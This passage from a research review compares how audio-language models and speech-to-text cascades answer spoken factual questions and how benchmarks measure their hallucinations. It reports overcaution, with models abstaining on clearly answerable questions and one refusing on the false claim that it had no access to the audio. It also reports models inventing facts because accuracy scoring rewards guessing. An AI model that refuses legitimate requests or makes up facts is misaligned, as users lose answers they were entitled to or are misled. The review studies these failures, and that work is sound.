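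Whisper's transcription errors cannot explain the LALM's lead on clean speech, because Qwen2.5-7B scored only 73% even with the exact typed questions. More likely, further training had changed the LALM's copy of the text model. The lead grew in noise, which is better evidence that the LALM recovered words that Whisper lost. A small transcription error can change a question. In an example that Jung and Choi translate into English, the transcript of a question about the Qing dynasty's calendar says "first dynasty" instead. Telling the text model that the transcript might contain errors did not reliably help.

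The two studies used different languages, tasks, models and kinds of noise, so both results can be right. Models that process audio directly can also get names wrong. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) compares a cascade with a speech model at 5 dB. Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", which misled the cascade, while the speech model could often recover the intended command. In another case, the speech model identified the type of request correctly but replaced "rap" with "rock". A similar error in a factual question could replace one country with another.

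### From classification to factual recall

TriviaQA was the only one of Billa's tests that used open-ended factual questions.

| System | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4% |
| Strong cascade (Whisper-large and Qwen2.5-7B) | 38.8% |
| Ultravox | 37.5% |
| Weak cascade (Whisper-small and Qwen2.5-7B) | 36.2% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 14.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 8.2% |

Ultravox came within 1.3 points of the strong cascade, but the two have different text models, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The two cascades make a fairer comparison because they share a text model. Replacing the large recognizer with a much smaller one lowered the score by only 2.6 points.

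Billa left TriviaQA out of the agreement analysis because its answers are open-ended, so there is no kappa or error overlap for factual recall. The claim that LALMs and cascades make the same factual errors is therefore partly an inference from classification tasks. AG News, which produced the most striking figures, is a weak basis for that inference because most of its questions can be answered from a few keywords. CommonsenseQA is closer to a factual test, and agreement on it was lower.

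Billa attributes Qwen2-Audio's 8.2% score to poor factual recall in Qwen2-7B, not to its audio processing. A TriviaQA score for the matched cascade would test this, but Billa doesn't report one. Without it, the low scores of Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal could come from a weak text model, a problem with the speech input, or both.

*VākQA*, the Telugu benchmark, tests the hypothesis more directly with factual questions from quiz videos. A judge model scored Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 1 to 5. The average was 3.63 when Gemini received the exact text, 3.40 and 3.09 when it received transcripts from two recognizers, and 3.28 when it received the audio directly. On average, direct audio performed like a cascade with a recognizer of middling accuracy, roughly as the hypothesis predicts.

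The results for individual questions fit this view less well. The better transcript scored the same as the exact text on 83% of questions, but direct audio did so on only 66%. Chance variation between runs may explain part of the difference. In one case, Gemini correctly answered "mango" to a typed question about the state fruit of Telangana, but answered the spoken version with Bathukamma, a festival, apparently because the Telugu words for "fruit" and "festival" sound similar.

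### Newer models with the same backbone

The LALMs in Billa's study are old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the answer-by-answer comparison on current ones. Two other studies compare the average accuracy of cascades and LALMs that share a text model. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions from two spoken benchmarks, MMSU (general knowledge and reasoning) and OBQA (elementary science). *S³-Bench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,980 science questions, most of them multiple-choice. Both present the questions in synthetic speech.

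| Text model | Questions | Typed, text model alone | Spoken, cascade | Spoken, LALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMSU and OBQA | 73.3% | 65.7% | 67.5% (DeSTA2.5-Audio) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMSU and OBQA | 77.7% | 75.6% | 77.6% (AlignChat) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMSU and OBQA | 77.7% | 75.6% | 71.3% (Qwen2.5-Omni) |
| Phi-4-7B | MMSU and OBQA | 79.4% | 73.4% | 63.2% (Phi-4-MM) |
| Qwen3-8B | S³-Bench | 61.8% | 60.4% | 56.2% (VocalNet) |

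DeSTA2.5-Audio and AlignChat use frozen text models, whose weights were not changed during speech training, and both LALMs slightly outperformed the matching cascade. The other three scored 4 to 10 points below theirs. The hypothesis fits frozen models best, because training that changes the backbone's weights can make it forget facts, and the LALM and cascade then share only the text model they started from. *FreezeEmpath* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its speech model has the same structure and speech-to-text training data as LLaMA-Omni2 but keeps the language model frozen, and it answers more spoken questions correctly.

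However, changes to the text model cannot explain most of the shortfall in the table. Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-MM still scored within about two points of the original text models on typed questions. Most of their loss appeared only when the questions were spoken.

Even so, the choice of text model can matter much more than whether the question is typed or spoken. On the open-ended questions in S³-Bench, Qwen3-8B answered 32% correctly when they were typed. When they were spoken, the cascade answered 30% correctly and VocalNet 27%. Typing the questions would therefore gain VocalNet about 6 points. GPT-5.5 answered 61% of the same typed questions correctly, 29 points more than Qwen3-8B. For a developer deciding what to improve, this difference is a better argument for the text-model view than strict equivalence.

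Mistakes in a transcript also do less harm than their number suggests. Liu and colleagues found that the cascade's recognizer got 44% of technical terms wrong, but the cascade still correctly answered 63% of the questions containing such terms, compared with 67% when the questions were typed. The answer options probably helped by giving the text model clues about what the question was.

### New facts that spoken questions do not reach

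Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the most serious challenge to the hypothesis in *Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields*. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni on typed questions and answers covering all 14,267 facts in the PopQA question set. The model then answered 91.9% of the questions correctly when they were typed, but 15.2% when they were spoken. When asked for the capital of Kansas, it answered "Topeka" to the typed question and "Manhattan", another city in Kansas, to the spoken one.

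If the model had converted speech to text internally and then processed it like typed text, the two scores should have been much closer. Using the model's internal state after a spoken question, Hsu and colleagues picked the matching typed question from 600 candidates half the time, compared with 0.17% by chance. So the model had kept a good deal of information about which question was asked, but often did not produce the answer it had learned.

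The gap is probably larger than it would be for facts from a model's original training, because intensive training on thousands of typed questions may make the answers depend on the typed form. The experiment also tested only one model on this full set, and it used synthetic speech. But developers do update models with text, and outdated facts are a main reason. If they train a LALM on text that replaces "Golob" with "Janša", they cannot assume that the model will also give the new name when someone asks aloud. In a cascade, the text model always receives text, so the update should also apply to spoken questions whenever the transcript is correct.

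## The view that speech input itself costs factual accuracy

Qwen2.5-Omni answered "Manhattan" when asked aloud for the capital of Kansas, but it answered the typed question correctly. The view that speech input itself reduces accuracy rests on errors of this kind. If many errors are like this, a better text model will not remove them, and tests with typed questions will miss them.

A LALM's score on spoken questions does not show how common such errors are, because training a text model to process speech can damage what it learned from text, which also lowers the score.

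### Separating forgetting from the loss due to speech

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models*, separate the two losses by running the same questions three times:

- T1 is the original text model's score on typed questions.
- T2 is the LALM's score on the same typed questions.
- T3 is the LALM's score when the questions are spoken.

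T1 minus T2 measures forgetting, the knowledge the model lost or can no longer use after speech training. T2 minus T3 measures the modality gap.

On SD-QA, the part of VoiceBench made up of short factual questions such as "Who is Sean Hannity?", the text model that LLaMA-Omni is built on, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 76.6. LLaMA-Omni scored 57.9 when the questions were typed and 39.7 when they were spoken. Forgetting therefore accounts for 18.7 points of the drop and speech input for 18.2. Comparing only 76.6 with 39.7 would attribute the whole drop of about 37 points to speech input, which is twice its actual effect.

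| LALM | T1 | T2 | T3 | Forgetting | Modality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 76.6 | 57.9 | 39.7 | 18.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 58.2 | 51.2 | 35.7 | 7.1 | 15.5 |
| MiniCPM | 68.5 | 63.1 | 50.7 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 68.5 | 61.4 | 58.2 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 22.3 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 10.9 | 2.1 |

Every model in the table lost accuracy at both steps, but in different proportions. Qwen2.5-Omni, the strongest of them, lost more accuracy to forgetting than to speech input. Mini-Omni2 scored only 11.4 on typed questions, so it had little accuracy to lose, and its small gap is not a good sign.

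Freeze-Omni gives cleaner evidence because its developers froze the text model, so training on speech did not make it forget facts. It still scored 53.5 on the spoken questions, compared with 64.9 for its text model on the typed ones.

Wang, Li and colleagues' table lists Qwen-7B-Chat as the text model behind Qwen2-Audio, but Billa's matched cascade paired Qwen2-Audio with Qwen2-7B. If Billa's pairing was wrong, that could explain why matching the backbone sometimes lowered agreement for this model.

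In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) split the loss in the same way under more controlled conditions. They built eight LALMs from four text models, using the same audio encoder and the same 1,604 hours of synthetic spoken questions for each. On five parts of VoiceBench, the LALMs scored on average 25 points lower with spoken input than the original text models did with typed input. Forgetting accounted for 8.8 points and the modality gap for 16.5.

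That average combines very different gaps for different kinds of question. In the researchers' detailed results, the modality gap averages about 9 points on SD-QA and 31 points on OBQA, the multiple-choice science test. An OBQA recording contains a question and four options, and the model must keep track of them all and reply with a letter. Two of the eight models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so they probably failed to handle the format. The SD-QA figure is the better guide for a short question about a prime minister.

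### What the spoken knowledge tests ask

The main spoken knowledge tests fall into open-ended and multiple-choice types.

Llama Questions and Web Questions are sets of short, open-ended general-knowledge questions. In *Chronological Thinking in Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Language Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used both to test a full-duplex model that they had trained on 2,700 hours of synthetic dialogue in a format like that of Llama Questions. Such training can raise a score by giving the model practice with the format, which makes comparisons with other models less fair.

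*SOVA-Bench* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) voiced 6,840 questions from TriviaQA, using synthetic voices modeled on recordings of real speakers, and kept only the questions that Whisper transcribed accurately. The best LALM, Freeze-Omni, answered 27% correctly, and a cascade answered 59% correctly. Much of the difference could come from the text models, because the cascade used GPT-4o mini and Freeze-Omni used the smaller Qwen2-7B.

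| Test | Questions | Answers and scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Questions, Web Questions | Short general-knowledge questions | Open-ended, usually matched against stored answers |
| Voiced TriviaQA (SOVA-Bench) | 6,840 trivia questions | Open-ended, scored by a GPT judge |
| SD-QA (VoiceBench) | Short factual questions | Open-ended, compared with reference answers |
| MMSU (VoiceBench) | 3,074 questions on many academic subjects | Multiple choice, written answer |
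| OBQA (VoiceBench) | 455 questions on elementary science | Multiple choice, written answer |
| VoxEval | 13,938 questions on 56 subjects | Multiple choice, spoken answer |

The VoiceBench counts for MMSU and OBQA come from Wang, Lu and colleagues. MMSU also tests reasoning, so a drop on it does not show that a model failed to recall a fact.

### VoxEval's speech-in, speech-out design

*VoxEval* (Cui, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses spoken questions and requires spoken answers, to test what a listener would hear. It takes its questions from 56 of MMLU's 57 subjects, leaving out high school computer science because those questions contain code that can't sensibly be read aloud. GPT-4o rewrote mathematical notation as speech, so "4 ÷ (2 + 8)" became "four divided by the sum of two and eight."

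Each recording contains five spoken examples with answers, followed by a question and its four options, all in the same voice. The model has to reply aloud, in the form "The correct answer is B." Whisper transcribes the reply, and a program searches the transcript for the letter. Cui, Jiao and colleagues also made versions with other voices, speaking styles and background noise.

With the standard voice, a cascade of Whisper and Llama 3.1 8B scored 55%. GLM-4-Voice, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 38%. The other four LALMs scored below the 25% expected from guessing: SPIRIT-LM 21%, Moshi 12%, TWIST 5% and SpeechGPT almost zero.

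Scores this low are weak evidence of the models' factual knowledge. A model with no knowledge would score about 25% if it always named a letter, so these four must often have failed to give a usable answer. SpeechGPT normally converts a question into text before it answers, but the researchers bypassed that step because it adds delay. SPIRIT-LM, the only one they could test with every combination of speech and text, scored 21% with speech in and speech out, and 18% with text in and text out. Since it did no better with text, speech could not have been the main obstacle.

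VoxEval is therefore a good test of whether a listener would receive a correct answer, but it reveals little about why a model answered incorrectly. To isolate the effect of speech, researchers would have to give each model the same questions as text and confirm that it can follow the answer format. These five models are also old by late-2026 standards.

### Recall and reasoning

Among newer LALMs, speech input seems to harm reasoning more than recall. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian et al., 2026) compared typed and spoken versions of MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), which tests reasoning. Qwen2.5-Omni lost 3.3 points on MMLU and 12.8 on BBH when the questions were spoken. The same model lost a similar amount, 3.2 points, on SD-QA.

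Most of the BBH loss came from problems in which the model has to follow a chain of statements about who is lying and who is telling the truth. Accuracy on these problems fell from 90% to 52%, while accuracy on navigation problems did not change.

The pattern is similar in mathematics. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni scored lower than its original text model on VoxEval's spoken mathematics questions, by 8 points at elementary level, 19 at high school level and 33 at college level. These differences combine the effects of forgetting and the modality gap. One plausible reason they grow with level is that a small uncertainty about one word does limited harm in a one-step question but can spoil every later step of a longer problem.

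Older models do not follow this rule. LLaMA-Omni lost about 59 points on spoken MMLU and 12 on BBH, and Qwen2-Audio lost 43 on MMLU and 2 on BBH. A model that already does badly on typed reasoning problems cannot lose much more on spoken ones, which may explain part of the reversal. Developers still cannot assume, without testing, that a model recalls facts as well from speech as from text.

The accuracy gap also understates how many answers change. In one run of 1,000 BBH problems, Qwen2.5-Omni got 233 right only when they were typed and 107 right only when they were spoken. The net loss was 126 problems, but correctness changed on 340. A speech benchmark that reports only average accuracy would miss most of these changes.

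### Why a model can hear the question and miss the answer

Xiang and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring how closely a model's internal representations of a spoken question match those of the same question in text. A representation is like an arrow with a direction and a length. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two arrows match, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. Euclidean distance also depends on their lengths.

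As a question passed through the layers of their LALMs, the speech and text arrows came to point in more similar directions, but the distance between them grew. The researchers then matched each text token *t* to the most similar piece of speech *s* and averaged the similarity over all *L* layers and all *N* tokens:

Alignment Path Score = (1 / *LN*) Σ max cos(*s*, *t*)

In LALMs trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones, this score accounted for 81% of the variation in the modality gap. Better-aligned models had smaller gaps. The relationship was much weaker when training changed all the weights.

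To test whether poor alignment causes errors, the researchers altered the model's representations while it answered SD-QA questions. For each question, they took the representations of the three pieces of speech that matched the text least well and rotated them to point in the same direction as the text. With the LoRA version of Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on spoken questions from 45.8% to 49.2%, closing nearly half of the gap to its typed score of 53.2%. Accuracy also rose for both versions of Qwen2.5-7B, but it fell from 36.5% to 32.9% for the version of Llama in which all the weights had changed.

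The individual corrections show two kinds of error, one of which is mishearing. When asked what people speak in Brittany, one model answered English, as if the question were about Britain. It answered Breton after the speech was turned toward the typed word, which in effect gave the model the correct word.

Another question was "What's the biggest wasp?" The model correctly answered "Asian giant hornet" when the question was typed but "tarantula hawk wasp" when it was spoken. After the change, it named the giant hornet. Its original answer to the spoken question was about wasps and their size, so it had evidently recognized the question, and its text model had the fact. An error like this would be hard to explain by a bad transcript or a gap in the training data, so it is the best kind of evidence that speech input itself reduces accuracy.

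The method can't fix an assistant in use because it needs the typed question, but it does help narrow down the cause. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* found that text prompts triggered factual recall in SPIRIT-LM much more readily than speech did, and its researchers suspected that differences in length were partly responsible. When Xiang and colleagues gave the speech vectors the same length as the text vectors, accuracy fell in seven of eight tests, and the altered model answered the wasp question with "the Great Barrier Reef".

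Hsu, Tian and colleagues found that speech and text representations became similar in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, yet the models still answered spoken questions less accurately than typed ones. They tracked the answer margin, which is the probability of the correct answer minus that of its strongest competitor. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the margins for typed and spoken questions separated in the last six of 28 layers. In Qwen2-Audio, by contrast, the speech and text representations never became very similar.

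The answer margins show where the typed and spoken forms of the question diverge, but not why. The researchers grouped the problems by whether the typed or the spoken answer was right, so the final margins were likely to differ somewhat. The problems also tested reasoning, and simple recall may fail at a different point.

One of their experiments suggests that the form of the audio matters even when the words are clear. They took 178 BBH problems that Qwen2.5-Omni had solved when typed but not when spoken, and played the recordings 20% faster. The model solved 61 of them, including 50 for which a speech recognizer had transcribed the original recording correctly. Overall accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, so the model must also have missed some problems at the faster speed that it had solved at the original speed.

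### How far training can close the gap

If the gap comes from a mismatch between speech and text, developers should be able to reduce it by training a LALM to respond to both in the same way. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, started by defining the mismatch precisely. Let *Q* be the original text model's probabilities for the next word and *P* the LALM's:

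Forgetting = Σ *D*(*Q* given text ‖ *P* given text)

Misalignment = Σ *D*(*P* given text ‖ *P* given speech)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose a LALM gives "Golob" a probability of 80% and "Janša" 20% after a typed question, but 50% each after the spoken version. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It would be zero if the two sets were the same.

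Neither formula includes the correct answer. A perfectly aligned LALM would say "Golob" aloud exactly as often as it writes it, so closing the modality gap does not correct outdated answers that come from the text model.

Cuervo and colleagues trained many versions of a 3-billion-parameter LALM. Misalignment accounted for 75% of the variation in their spoken scores, and forgetting explained little of the rest. With the usual training method, training on more audiobooks and conversations made misalignment worse. Distillation, which trains the LALM to reproduce the original text model's probabilities, reduced it.

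Some misalignment remained because speech recordings cover fewer topics than written text, so the researchers generated a small amount of synthetic speech on the topics where the LALM differed most from its text model. This raised spoken accuracy on OBQA from 65.5% to 76.7% but hardly changed accuracy on a test about everyday stories. Speech input may therefore reduce accuracy most on technical or obscure facts that people rarely mention in recordings.

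The finished SALAD models scored an average of 4.6 points (3B) and 6.2 points (7B) below their text models across six tests. These losses include both forgetting and the modality gap. Comparable cascades lost 2.5 and 2.2 points, so distillation had not yet made direct speech input as accurate as a good transcript.

Distillation also helps with open-ended factual questions. Wang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni on its text model's answers, using about 67,000 examples. Its spoken SD-QA score rose from 58.2 to 60.9, and its modality gap shrank from 3.2 to 2.3 points. When they trained it on the spoken examples with the dataset's own answers instead, its spoken score fell to 53.4.

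The smallest gap comes from a model that receives a transcript. Cui, Li and colleagues' TextPro-SLM uses a modified version of Whisper to transcribe the question, then gives the text model the transcript and a summary of how the speaker sounded. The 7B version scored an average of 0.7 points below its original text model across six multiple-choice tests, compared with 3.1 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 4.3 for an ordinary cascade.

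Speech input still lowered TextPro-SLM's scores on some tests, although its average loss was only 0.7 points. It lost 4.2 points on MMSU, but small gains on other tests offset much of that loss. On college mathematics it was still 10.9 points behind. The researchers had also trained it on spoken multiple-choice questions, after noticing that Whisper became less reliable when a recording contained answer options. The unmodified text model lost an average of 3.6 points when given the same transcripts, so training on this kind of input made a difference. The researchers did not test open-ended factual questions.

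This result supports part of each view. The loss nearly disappears when the text model receives text, which suggests that the usual way of feeding speech into a LALM causes much of the loss. But TextPro-SLM is nearly a cascade, and like a cascade it cannot use its summary of the speaker's voice to correct a wrong word in the transcript.

### Commercial voice systems

The gap is harder to measure in commercial systems, because outsiders often cannot tell which text model a voice system uses. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, compared voice systems with text models from the same companies. To test factual accuracy, they used synthetic speech to ask 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. They transcribed the spoken answers and had GPT-4o grade them.

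| System | Factual questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text | 48.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-realtime, voice | 27.4% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text | 31.6% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, voice | 17.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5 in a cascade, voice | 31.0% | 59.1% |

The 21-point factual gap between GPT-5 and GPT-realtime cannot be attributed to speech alone, because they are different models and only GPT-5 could search the web. GPT-realtime was 10 points behind GPT-4o, an older text model that could also search. The two Gemini systems are a fairer comparison because both could search, and the voice version was still 15 points behind. Even so, Lin and colleagues say their comparison cannot isolate the effect of speech. OpenAI has since released GPT-Live, so the 2025 figures may not reflect the gap in its current voice products.

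Lin and colleagues suggest that real-time speech is itself part of the problem. A text model can work through a question and revise its reasoning before it answers, whereas a voice system has to start talking within a second or two and cannot take back what it has said. This would explain why accuracy falls much more in mathematics than in factual recall.

The cascade shows that a system can also lose accuracy after it has understood the question. It used GPT-5 to work out the answer and a smaller, faster model to rephrase it for speech. It scored 17 points below GPT-5 on the factual questions, although both could search. Transcription errors may account for some of that gap, but the cascade also produced more unsupported claims and contradictions than the average system in the study. A better audio encoder would not fix errors that the second model introduces.

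## The view that unsupported claims matter more than wrong answers

Suppose someone asks three assistants who the prime minister of Slovenia is. One answers "Janez Janša, since March 2026", another makes up a name, and the third answers "I don't know". A typical accuracy score gives full marks to the first answer, although Janša took office in June, and zero to the other two. Researchers who care most about unsupported claims object that this score ignores the invented date and rates an honest "I don't know" no higher than a made-up name that could mislead the user.

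### How accuracy scores reward guessing

When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this helps explain why models still invent facts, because developers select and tune models by such scores.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy but gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

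An error penalty changes this. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −*L*. A model that has a probability *p* of being right will score *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average if it answers, which is better than abstaining only if *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1, it should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3, the threshold rises to 75%. At a penalty of 1, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4.

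The harm an error does depends on the use, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. They tested this on SimpleQA with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers conflict. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered every model's score. When the question stated the penalty, the safeguard raised every model's score. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

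Error penalties work only if a model's confidence reflects its chance of being right. A model may be very confident in an outdated answer, and in the Wikidata study confidence was a weak indicator of which facts had changed. They therefore work better against invented facts than against outdated ones.

### What closed questions miss

Earlier hallucination tests for LALMs mostly used closed questions, which have a fixed set of answers. *HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 5,720 questions about speech, environmental sounds and music, most of them yes/no. Its software checks keywords in each reply against the stored answer.

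The correct answer to one question, whether two speakers' voices overlap, is yes. Qwen2-Audio answered yes, with the explanation that the voices ran from 0.00 to 2.39 seconds and from 2.47 to 4.95 seconds. Those times do not overlap, so the explanation contradicts the answer, but the reply counted as correct.

Another question asks what the speaker says in a recording with no intelligible speech. GPT-4o-Audio produced a sentence about rising tuition costs, and Kimi-Audio replied "I don't know." Zhao and colleagues list both answers as errors.

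Refusals also distort the model rankings. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average accuracy of eleven models on the speech questions (17%), but it refused often on most of these tasks, so its score is poor evidence of how much it hallucinates. But some refusals are real faults. In the overlap example, Gemini refused on the false grounds that it had no access to the audio.

*AHa-Bench*, a smaller test from 2025, covers errors about what was said, errors about how something sounded, and confusion between the two. Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) say in *MISHAP-Bench* that it also relies mainly on yes/no questions. They had people reassess 1,000 model responses from each of the two benchmarks. The original scoring gave a much higher hallucination rate than the human annotators did on both, because it counted admissions of uncertainty, corrections of misleading questions and incomplete but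 supported answers as hallucinations.

Closed questions can also make models look more careful than they are. *Audio Hallucination Attacks* compares asking directly whether an absent sound is present with asking a question that assumes it is. Gemini 3 Pro treated the sound as present 11% of the time when asked directly and 60% of the time when the question assumed it.

### The questions in MISHAP-Bench

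Soi and colleagues score groundedness, which means that a response presents something as fact only if the relevant evidence supports it. They distinguish two kinds of failure:

- A context hallucination is a claim about the recording that the recording does not support.
- A knowledge hallucination is a claim about a related topic that outside facts do not support.

The test uses 3,000 audio clips, split equally among music, environmental sounds and speech. The speech comes from LibriSpeech (audiobook recordings) and Common Voice (short recordings by volunteers). A language model wrote two context questions and two knowledge questions for each clip, for a total of 12,000. The questions are open-ended, and each is meant to elicit an unsupported claim from the model being tested.

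The context questions misdescribe the clip. For example, one asks how many times a cat meows in a recording of a doorbell. The knowledge questions use four strategies:

| Strategy | Example | Grounded reply |
|---|---|---|
| Niche specifics | Asks for the exact date of the atomic strike that followed Hiroshima | 9 August 1945, or "I don't know" |
| Unknowable provenance | Asks who recorded a clip of shattering glass, and with which microphone | The recording cannot show this |
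| False authority | Cites the "Mridangam Rhythm Atlas", an invented book about a South Indian drum | No such source is known |
| False premise | Describes Alberta as a US state | Alberta is a Canadian province |

The models receive these questions as typed text alongside the clip and reply in text, so MISHAP-Bench does not test whether a model understands a spoken question or pronounces its answer correctly. The part closest to a voice assistant's work is the 2,000 knowledge questions about speech clips, where the model has to process speech and then make claims about the world.

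### How the judge reaches a verdict

No single stored answer can cover every grounded reply to an open question, so a judge model, Qwen3.8-27B, assesses each response. Suppose that a speaker in a clip mentions Slovenia, and the typed question asks who became its prime minister in June 2026. The model replies "Robert Golob". The judge would proceed as follows:

1. It receives the question, the response, a written description of the clip and a rubric for this question. The rubric says what would make a response hallucinated and what would make it grounded. The judge does not hear the clip.
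2. It reads the whole response and picks out the specific claims, in this case Golob's name.
3. For a knowledge question, it can search the web up to three times. Its instructions tell it to search for the exact claim, not just the general topic.
4. It decides whether the results confirm or refute the claim, or are insufficient, and gives a verdict of "grounded" or "hallucinated". It also records whether the model abstained, asserted an answer or accepted a false premise.

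The search would show that Janša took over in June, so the judge would probably rule the response hallucinated, just as it would an invented name. Bang and colleagues would not call "Golob" a hallucination, but MISHAP-Bench does not make that distinction, so its knowledge rates may include some outdated answers.

The judge also counts a response as grounded if the model rejects a false premise but adds a wrong fact, or if the model's only error on a knowledge question is mishearing the clip. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that the judge rules hallucinated, so it excludes some false answers.

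Soi and colleagues developed the judge using 1,000 responses that seven graduate researchers had labeled by checking each claim. They revised the rubrics and instructions where the judge disagreed with these labels, and gave the judge six of the labeled responses as examples. The final judge agreed with people on 90.1% of responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.797. People agreed with one another slightly more often, by 4.2 percentage points, and their kappa was 0.08 higher.

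This agreement is good but probably somewhat lower on new responses, since the researchers improved the judge on the same set they used to measure it. They also tried three versions of the rubrics and three of the instructions and kept the best. Adding rubrics helped most. Adding web search hardly changed agreement, perhaps partly because many verdicts need no search, as nothing online could support a claim about an invented book.

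*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the research paper that accompanied OpenAI's article, notes that judge models sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct. About one in ten of the judge's verdicts differs from a person's, so a difference of less than a point between two models' scores means little.

### How often models made unsupported claims

Soi and colleagues tested ten models. These are the rates for nine of them:

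| Model | Speech, context | Speech, knowledge | All 12,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 37.2% | 18.1% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.5% | 19.9% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 29.4% | 31.3% | 53.6% |
| Kimi-Audio | 30.9% | 35.4% | 50.5% |
| Covo-Audio | 46.6% | 43.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 38.0% | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 48.5% | 63.8% | 64.2% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 58.0% | 66.8% | 71.8% |
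| MiMo-Audio | 63.9% | 68.3% | 74.8% |

Gemini's overall rate of 36.5% is a poor guide to its rate on speech, because music and environmental sounds account for most of it. Its rate was 54% on music and 15% on speech. Speech contains words that a model can check the question against, whereas a drum pattern is harder to interpret.

A model can recognize the words in a recording and still invent facts about its subject. On speech, eight of the ten models had a higher knowledge rate than context rate, and Gemini's knowledge rate was twice its context rate. These results give some support to the text-model view.

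These rates are useful for comparing how models respond to misleading questions in English. They don't estimate how often a voice assistant invents facts in everyday use, because every question in the benchmark contains some kind of trap, and few people ask about a nonexistent book.

### Equal rates, unequal usefulness

A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by rarely answering. Suppose that two assistants each receive 100 questions, 80 of which have an answer:

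| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported answers | 60 | 5 |
| "I don't know" when no answer exists | 20 | 20 |
| "I don't know" when an answer exists | 0 | 55 |
| Unsupported answers | 20 | 20 |
| Hallucination rate | 20% | 20% |

A is far more useful, although the hallucination rates are equal. B is also less trustworthy when it answers, because 20 of its 25 answers are unsupported, compared with 20 of A's 80. A score with an error penalty of 1 gives A 40 points and B −15.

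Qwen2.5-Omni behaved somewhat like B. It abstained on about three quarters of the knowledge questions about sound and speech. On the speech questions, the judge ruled another 18% of its responses hallucinated, leaving roughly 7% as supported answers and corrections. Abstaining was the right response to many of these questions, so the high abstention rate does not show that the model was too cautious. But a user could not conclude from its low hallucination rate that it knows many facts.

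Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 3.7 Flash had almost the same knowledge rate across all clips, 23.9% and 24.4%, but their rates differed widely by type of question. When a question asked for unknowable details about a recording, the rate was 1% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 34% for Gemini. When a question contained a false premise, it was 55% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 26% for Gemini. Gemini would therefore be the safer choice for a user who asks a follow-up question based on a mistaken fact.

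A model may also abstain often regardless of whether it can answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested text models on concepts that do not exist, and found that the models that abstained most tended to abstain more on real concepts too. *SURE-Voice* (2026) instructed Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio to abstain if a recording had no clear speech, but they also abstained too often when the speech was clear. A fair test therefore needs answerable questions too, which is why *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) reports unnecessary refusals separately.

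### Suppressing unsupported claims as the model answers

Soi and colleagues also tested four forms of contrastive decoding, which changes how a model chooses each word without retraining it. The model computes scores for the possible next tokens twice, once normally (*z*) and once under conditions that should make unsupported answers more likely (*z*⁻). It then chooses from the adjusted scores:

*z*′ = *γz* − *δz*⁻

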